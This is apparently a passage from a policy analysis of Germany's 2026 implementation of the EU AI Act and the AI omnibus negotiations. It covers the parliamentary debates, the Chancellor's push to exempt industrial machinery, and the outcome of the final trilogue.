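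The Bundesregierung's bill, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), divides supervision among many bodies. The Federal Network Agency would supervise a private company that sells or uses the hiring program. If a city administration used the same program, an authority of its federal state would supervise it. An independent chamber within the agency would oversee high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and the courts. The government put the cost at about 49 million euros a year, two thirds of it for the states and municipalities.

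Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, opened the debate by telling MPs about a young founder from Munich whose AI makes production up to 20 percent more efficient. Her first customer was an American company, which he blamed on slower and more complicated rules in Europe. In the official text of his speech, *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (2026), Wildberger said that the government was pressing for improvements through the AI omnibus but had to name its authorities in any case. The anecdote is weak evidence about the AI Act because most of the high-risk duties had not yet started, and software that only makes production more efficient would often not be high-risk.

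Of the thirteen speakers recorded in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 66. Sitzung* (2026), only Sonja Lemke of the Left party discussed the postponement itself. She accused the government of working in Brussels to delay the rules for high-risk AI while the Bundestag was debating how to apply them. She argued that the delay suited the government because it left time to introduce more high-risk systems, such as the police software of the American company Palantir. She also said lives were at stake in medicine and border control. Her argument is stronger for police systems than for medicine, because medical devices must already pass safety checks under their own EU law.

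Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens said that the delay in the German law was leaving companies in legal uncertainty, and that the government was trying to weaken protections in Brussels because the "Big Tech lobby" wanted it to. Her party colleague Franziska Brantner called the AI Act "our first line of defence", though she accepted careful simplification. She also warned that supervision by sixteen federal states would repeat Germany's problems with the GDPR. Wildberger had said earlier in the debate that constitutional law limits how far the government can centralise supervision.

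The Social Democrats govern with Merz but sounded more cautious than his party. Carolin Wagner defended the Act as a necessary framework and argued that innovations that serve people will not fail because of regulation. She thought the omnibus negotiations were moving in a better direction in some areas, such as the planned ban on non-consensual pornographic AI. Johannes Schätzl said he trusted Wildberger to strike the right balance, but added that deregulation does not guarantee innovation. Neither opposed the delay their government had requested.

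The CDU/CSU speakers supported Wildberger's efforts in Brussels without rejecting regulation. Hansjörg Durz said that the Act was not yet friendly enough to innovation and thanked the minister for negotiating persistently, which he said had already brought relief for industry and smaller firms. Ralph Brinkhaus thought Germany would have written a different law on its own, but that having no regulation would be wrong. He said Germany now had to apply the law as it stood because the deadlines had passed.

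The AfD wanted far more than a delay. When Brantner said that the party wanted to scrap the AI Act completely, its MP Robin Jünger called out "Right!" He had earlier mocked Merz for promising less bureaucracy while his government created 43 new posts at the Federal Network Agency. His colleague Ruben Rupp was somewhat more moderate. He accepted some risk management, but wanted national rules that depend on a company's users or revenue and apply only after problems appear. He also argued that the Act strengthens the dominant American companies by burdening German ones. The Greens also warned of American dominance but blamed weaker rules for it, and neither party gave figures.

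The Bundestag passed an amended bill on 11 June 2026, ten months after the EU deadline. The coalition voted for it, and the AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against it, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. MPs had added a later evaluation of the supervisory structure and a register for certain high-risk systems. Bitkom, the digital industry association, welcomed the law in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) because companies would finally know which authority was responsible for them. Heise online reported that civil society groups shared the opposition's concerns about fundamental rights and unclear responsibilities.

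### The Bundesrat and the government's promise on protection

The federal states were divided. On 19 December 2025 the Bundesrat adopted a resolution calling for a review of the EU's AI rules. Its committees then drew up contradictory recommendations on the AI omnibus for the plenary session of 27 March 2026.

The committees for European affairs and for the economy supported both the link between deadlines and standards and the relief for small mid-caps. The labour and social affairs committee opposed the longer deadlines and the relief, warning that systems with discriminatory effects could remain in use for longer without full regulation. Several committees, including the legal committee, defended the duty to train staff, and one recommendation was to extend it. The committees for European affairs and for internal affairs wanted wider exemptions for the police. These were competing texts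 for the plenary to vote on, so none of them represents the view of the Bundesrat as a whole.

The government replied to the December resolution on 21 April 2026, saying it wanted real simplification without reducing the AI Act's level of protection. The Commission had argued similarly in November that its proposal changed neither which systems the Act covers nor the substantive requirements for them. The delay itself would not change the requirements, since the maker of a new hiring program would have to meet the same ones from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Until then, applicants would have to rely on data protection and anti-discrimination laws, which already apply but do not require the maker to check its training data for bias before selling the program.

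Some of the lost protection could be permanent. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Commission wanted to move this cut-off along with the start date. A hiring program first sold to private employers in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but with the delay it could stay exempt as long as its design did not change significantly. The labour committee cited Article 111 when it objected to the longer deadlines, and the government's statement does not address this point.

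Other requests in the same statement are even harder to reconcile with the promise. The government said it had argued for removing certain uses from Annex III, but did not name them. It also wanted the Commission to clarify that simple statistical models, such as linear and logistic regression, are not AI systems under the Act. Logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted set of factors, and banks have long used it for credit scoring. Such models are easier to inspect than large neural networks, which is a reasonable argument for lighter rules. But a hiring program that uses logistic regression can still learn to rank women lower from past hiring decisions, and the government's change would leave the program's maker with no duties under the Act.

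## March to December 2026: from delay to an exemption for industry

### Merz asks for more than time

In its October 2025 paper, the German government had asked for more time and better coordination with product law, but had left machines inside the AI Act. Merz began to ask for more in the spring of 2026. On 19 March, after a meeting of EU leaders in Brussels, he promised a "thorough review of the entire regulatory framework" for AI, according to osna.fm's *German Chancellor Merz Calls for Full Overhaul of EU AI Rules*. He said industry, including start-ups, had a fairly long list of proposals and many of them would be included in the law, but he did not name any. He also spoke of a mandate for "another" omnibus on AI. It is unclear whether he meant a new package or the one that two European Parliament committees had voted on the day before.

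He was more specific on 19 April, when he opened the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair. According to heise online's *Chancellor Merz*, he promised to work for easier AI rules and, if possible, for "freeing industrial AI from the current, too narrow corset" of EU regulation. Rinke and Burger report in *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* that he wanted more freedom for industrial AI than for consumer AI. Merz argued that Brussels had planned the rules many years ago without anticipating how widely companies would use AI. That criticism is fair for chatbots, but the Commission's first draft already covered AI in machines.

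"Industrial AI" is also a broad term. *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«* (Edinger, 2026), a critical article in the left-wing daily junge Welt, lists some of the products shown in Hanover: software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance, AI agents that organise production, and robots for assembly lines. Most maintenance software would not count as high-risk, so its makers would gain very little from an exemption. In practice the dispute was about AI that keeps people safe, such as the camera in the robot cell, and about products like medical devices.

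The demand came from industry. ZVEI, the association of the German electrical and digital industry, had complained for some time about "double regulation". Just before the fair, its president, Gunther Kegel, called for a more industry-friendly AI Act. The mechanical engineering association VDMA and the Federation of German Industries (BDI) mainly used the fair to demand lower costs and structural reforms, heise online reported.

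On 20 April, Merz also met the companies of "Made for Germany", an investment initiative, and greeted Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, as the representative of all its founders (Merz (2026), in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*). He singled out Busch again in June, when he told an industry audience about the change to the AI rules, so Siemens probably played some part in the campaign, although Merz did not say what it had done. On 23 April, two associations of digital companies reminded Merz and Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, of their words in Hanover and urged them to act in the omnibus negotiations (BVDW und eco (2026), in *Jetzt handeln, um KI-Anwendung in Deutschland zu stärken!*).

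### One robot cell, two laws

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and replaces an older directive. The maker of the robot cell would have had to follow both it and the AI Act, and the two overlap in many places:

| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Assess and reduce dangers to health and safety, including those from "self-evolving" software | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use |
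| Training data | No general quality standard | Relevant, sufficiently representative and checked for bias |
| Records | Data on safety decisions, if the software is self-evolving | Automatic logs for every high-risk system |
| Human control | People must be able to stop the machine and correct it | A person must be able to overrule or stop the system |
| Proof | Technical file, declaration of conformity, CE mark | The same, combined with the machinery file |

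The row on training data shows the clearest difference. If the robot's camera was trained mainly on pictures of people standing up, it may miss a worker who kneels to pick up a tool. The Machinery Regulation already requires the maker to prevent that injury. The AI Act also requires the maker to check whether the training pictures cover the situations the camera will meet. This extra check is useful for someone working next to the robot, though a careful manufacturer would do it anyway.

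ZVEI's *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* argues for a single law. The association wanted to merge the two sections of Annex I, so that all 13 product laws in Section A would be treated like those for cars and aircraft in Section B. The EU would then write the AI Act's requirements into each product law instead of applying them directly to manufacturers, who would go through one assessment. ZVEI said 48 industry associations supported the idea and insisted that the level of protection would stay the same.

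The AI Act already allows a manufacturer to combine the two assessments, but ZVEI argued that this does not help enough. Both sets of requirements still apply, even where they overlap. Many of the outside assessors did not yet have approval under the AI Act, so manufacturers often could not use the combined procedure. And without harmonised standards, manufacturers needed those same assessors. A delay would give the EU time to approve assessors and finish the standards. It would not resolve the contradictions in ZVEI's example from medicine, where the AI Act and the medical device rules define a "substantial change" to a product differently, and medical law weighs a device's risks against its benefits while the AI Act aims to minimise risk.

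ZVEI also cites the Commission's estimate that a single high-risk product could cost a company up to 319,000 euros extra, or 23,850 to 40,400 euros if the company can build on existing procedures. Machine makers already assess risks under product law, so the lower range probably fits them better. ZVEI expects higher costs and points out that they weigh more heavily on industrial AI because companies sell it in small numbers. It puts the cost of the two-track system at 30 billion euros over five years but does not explain the calculation. That would equal the extra cost of about 94,000 products at 319,000 euros each, or about 740,000 at 40,400 euros each.

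### What critics feared

The European consumer organisation BEUC argued that a special rule for machinery weakens consumer protection, because machines whose failure could injure people would no longer fall under AI supervision (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). ZVEI lists and answers the objections of other critics, who feared that the merger would split up a law meant to apply across all sectors, create a regulatory gap, or effectively abolish the AI Act.

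ZVEI's answer to the last objection is convincing. The prohibitions, the rules for general-purpose models and the duties for Annex III systems would remain, so a machine builder that uses the hiring program to rank job applicants would still have duties as a user. ZVEI replied to the objection about fragmentation that supervision is already spread across many national authorities. This is true, but it supports better coordination at least as much as it supports separate rules.

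The objection about a gap is the strongest. Under the Section B approach, the AI requirements bind a manufacturer only after the EU has written them into the product law. ZVEI replied that the existing system also has gaps, because the standards are missing, and that the Commission can add requirements through delegated acts faster than the EU can pass a new law. But the Commission had missed its own deadline for the AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems, which gives little reason to expect it to act quickly. Until the requirements are added, the maker of the camera would have to meet the general safety rules for machines but no specific rule about training data.

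### The failed trilogue and the agreement of 7 May

The Parliament had adopted the merger on 26 March as part of its negotiating position, but the Council's position was narrower. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, a speech given in Hanover the day after Merz spoke, Wildberger (2026) complained that the Council's position "does not go far enough" and demanded an end to double requirements for high-risk AI in industries that already have their own rules. The German government was therefore closer to the Parliament on this question than to the member states' common position in the Council.

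The trilogue broke down in late April. Köver reports that the negotiators could not agree on how to treat high-risk AI in products that sector laws already cover, and Mondaq, a legal news service, also traces the delay in the talks to Annex I. Nobody was arguing about postponing the rules for the hiring program, but the breakdown put that postponement at risk too, because the new law had to be in force by 2 August. Berlin's demand for an exemption therefore threatened the delay it had sought earlier. But the deadline also put pressure on governments that disliked the exemption but wanted the delay.

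Negotiators reached a deal overnight on 6–7 May. The high-risk duties would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, as the Parliament had proposed. The negotiators also reached a compromise on products.

The AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the Commission may add health and safety requirements to that regulation for AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The camera in the robot cell can therefore still be high-risk, but the requirements for its maker will be in machinery law. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that the sector rules must maintain equivalent health and safety protection.

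Toys, lifts, medical devices and watercraft stay under the AI Act. Where the laws specific to these products contain similar requirements for AI, the Commission can limit the AI Act's application through implementing acts, which do not need a new vote in the Parliament. BEUC called this a back door for future deregulation. The requirement for similar rules limits this power, but the Commission will judge how similar they are. The Commission also has to publish guidance on how makers of these products can comply with as little effort as possible.

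The agreement also narrows the term "safety component". A feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone's health or safety. The camera would still count, because its failure could injure a worker.

The Commission did not get everything it had proposed. Providers who consider their Annex III system exempt must still register it in the EU database. Providers of generative AI that was on the market before 2 August 2026 got until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic content, two months less than the Commission had wanted. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes that this extra time does not cover the other transparency duties, such as those for deepfakes.

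The ban on "nudifier" apps became part of the agreement after users of the chatbot Grok made millions of sexualised deepfakes within a few days at the start of the year, Köver reports. It covers AI systems that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual acts without consent, and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers may sell image generators only with adequate safeguards against such content, and the ban also applies to people who use AI to create it. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance feared that the word "identifiable" would leave loopholes. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

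The Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for the hiring program would have begun six days later. The Commission had proposed changing two regulations, the AI Act and one on aviation safety. The final law also changes the Machinery Regulation, as Cuatrecasas notes, because the exemption for machines was added during the negotiations.

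### What Berlin asked for and what it got

The delay is 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site about the Act, gives the same figures and adds that the EU did not roll back anything already in force. The maker of the hiring program therefore got four months more than the 12 Berlin had asked for. The maker of the robot cell got the 12 months it had asked for, along with the exemption.

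| German request | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties 12 months later | 16 months later for Annex III, 12 for Annex I |
| No fundamental rights impact assessment | Apparently kept |
| Simpler quality management for firms with up to 249 employees | Relief for small and medium-sized firms, extended to small mid-caps |
| Research exemption to cover real-world use | Apparently no general extension; new regulatory sandboxes |
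| New criteria for "systemic risk" | Apparently unchanged |
| Same terms in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation | Largely overtaken by the machinery exemption |
| Existing product assessors to check the AI too | For machines, through the Machinery Regulation |
| Added in April 2026: industrial AI out of the Act where possible | Machines out; other products only where their own laws have similar AI rules |

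The entries marked "apparently" rest on Loyens & Loeff's overview of the amendments. The overview does not mention a deletion of Article 27, a new test for systemic risk, or the government's April requests to take certain uses off the Annex III list and to exclude simple statistical models. A law firm advising companies would be unlikely to leave out any of these changes. A city administration that uses the hiring program should therefore still expect to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only from December 2027.

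For research, the law offers supervised testing instead of a broader exemption. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports new regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. But the law gives member states until 2 August 2027 to set up their national sandboxes, so some companies will have to wait longer for access.

Merz claimed the result on machines as a German success. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie*, given to ZVEI on 20 May, Merz (2026) said his government had pushed to exempt machines "largely" from the AI Act, and that Germany could now fully exploit AI in this industry. On 23 June, in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Tag der Industrie*, he called the change an overdue correction and said persuading the other member states had taken considerable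 effort. The Council had moved a long way from its starting position towards Berlin's by May, which supports his account. But the Parliament had wanted an even broader change before Merz spoke in Hanover, so the credit is not only his. His claim about fully exploiting AI goes too far, because the Commission may still write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they could be much like the old ones.

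### Verdicts on the law

Business unanimously welcomed the later deadlines, but industry associations had wanted more for industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026). Consumer advocates feared the compromise would weaken protection. ZVEI had asked for all 13 product laws to move, but only machinery did, and BEUC thought even that was too much.

Before the deal, ZVEI warned that a delay without structural reform would only postpone the problems. Raposo similarly concluded that the EU had only gained time with the finished law. This is largely true for makers of medical devices, who got another year but still face conflicting definitions. It is less true for machine builders, whose legal position has changed. Loyens & Loeff say the extensions don't change the substance of the Act's risk-based framework, which is true for the hiring program but overlooks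 the legal change for machines.

BEUC's warning is hard to test so far. No machine has yet been on the market under the new rules, and how much protection the exemption removes will depend on the Commission's requirements. If the Commission copies the duty to check training data into machinery law, the worker beside the robot loses little. Otherwise, nobody will have to examine the camera's training pictures before an accident happens.

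### The government's position in late 2026

Merz struck a different tone at the government's Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 November, saying that AI must follow human values and that people and their dignity must remain at the centre of policy, according to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Shake Hands mit Maschine* (2026). He also called for more speed and said that Germany must and wants to become a front-runner. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), a comment by a digital rights group, welcomed his statement that AI is a matter of social policy but objected that the summit had hardly any critical voices and that the government tends to favour deregulation at EU level.

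At the summit the government also presented the final report of its AI task force, which the digital ministry led. According to the report, the next 12 to 18 months will be decisive for narrowing Germany's gap with the United States and China. It calls for at least 80 percent of large companies and 55 percent of small and medium-sized ones to use AI by 2030. The duties for Annex III systems will begin 13 months after the summit, within the period the report calls decisive, and those for Annex I systems will begin after that period. This timing may give the government a motive to ask for another postponement, but the reports and comments on the summit mention no new German demand about the AI Act.

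In Brussels, the government is now focusing on data protection. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, writes that it wants to weaken the GDPR so that AI providers can train language models on personal data. He argues that this contradicts Merz's speech, because the dominant American and Chinese companies would benefit most and ordinary people would lose rights. In May, Merz repeated to ZVEI his call to put data security ahead of data protection. German start-ups would also gain access to more data. But a weaker GDPR would also affect job applicants, who have to rely on it until December 2027.
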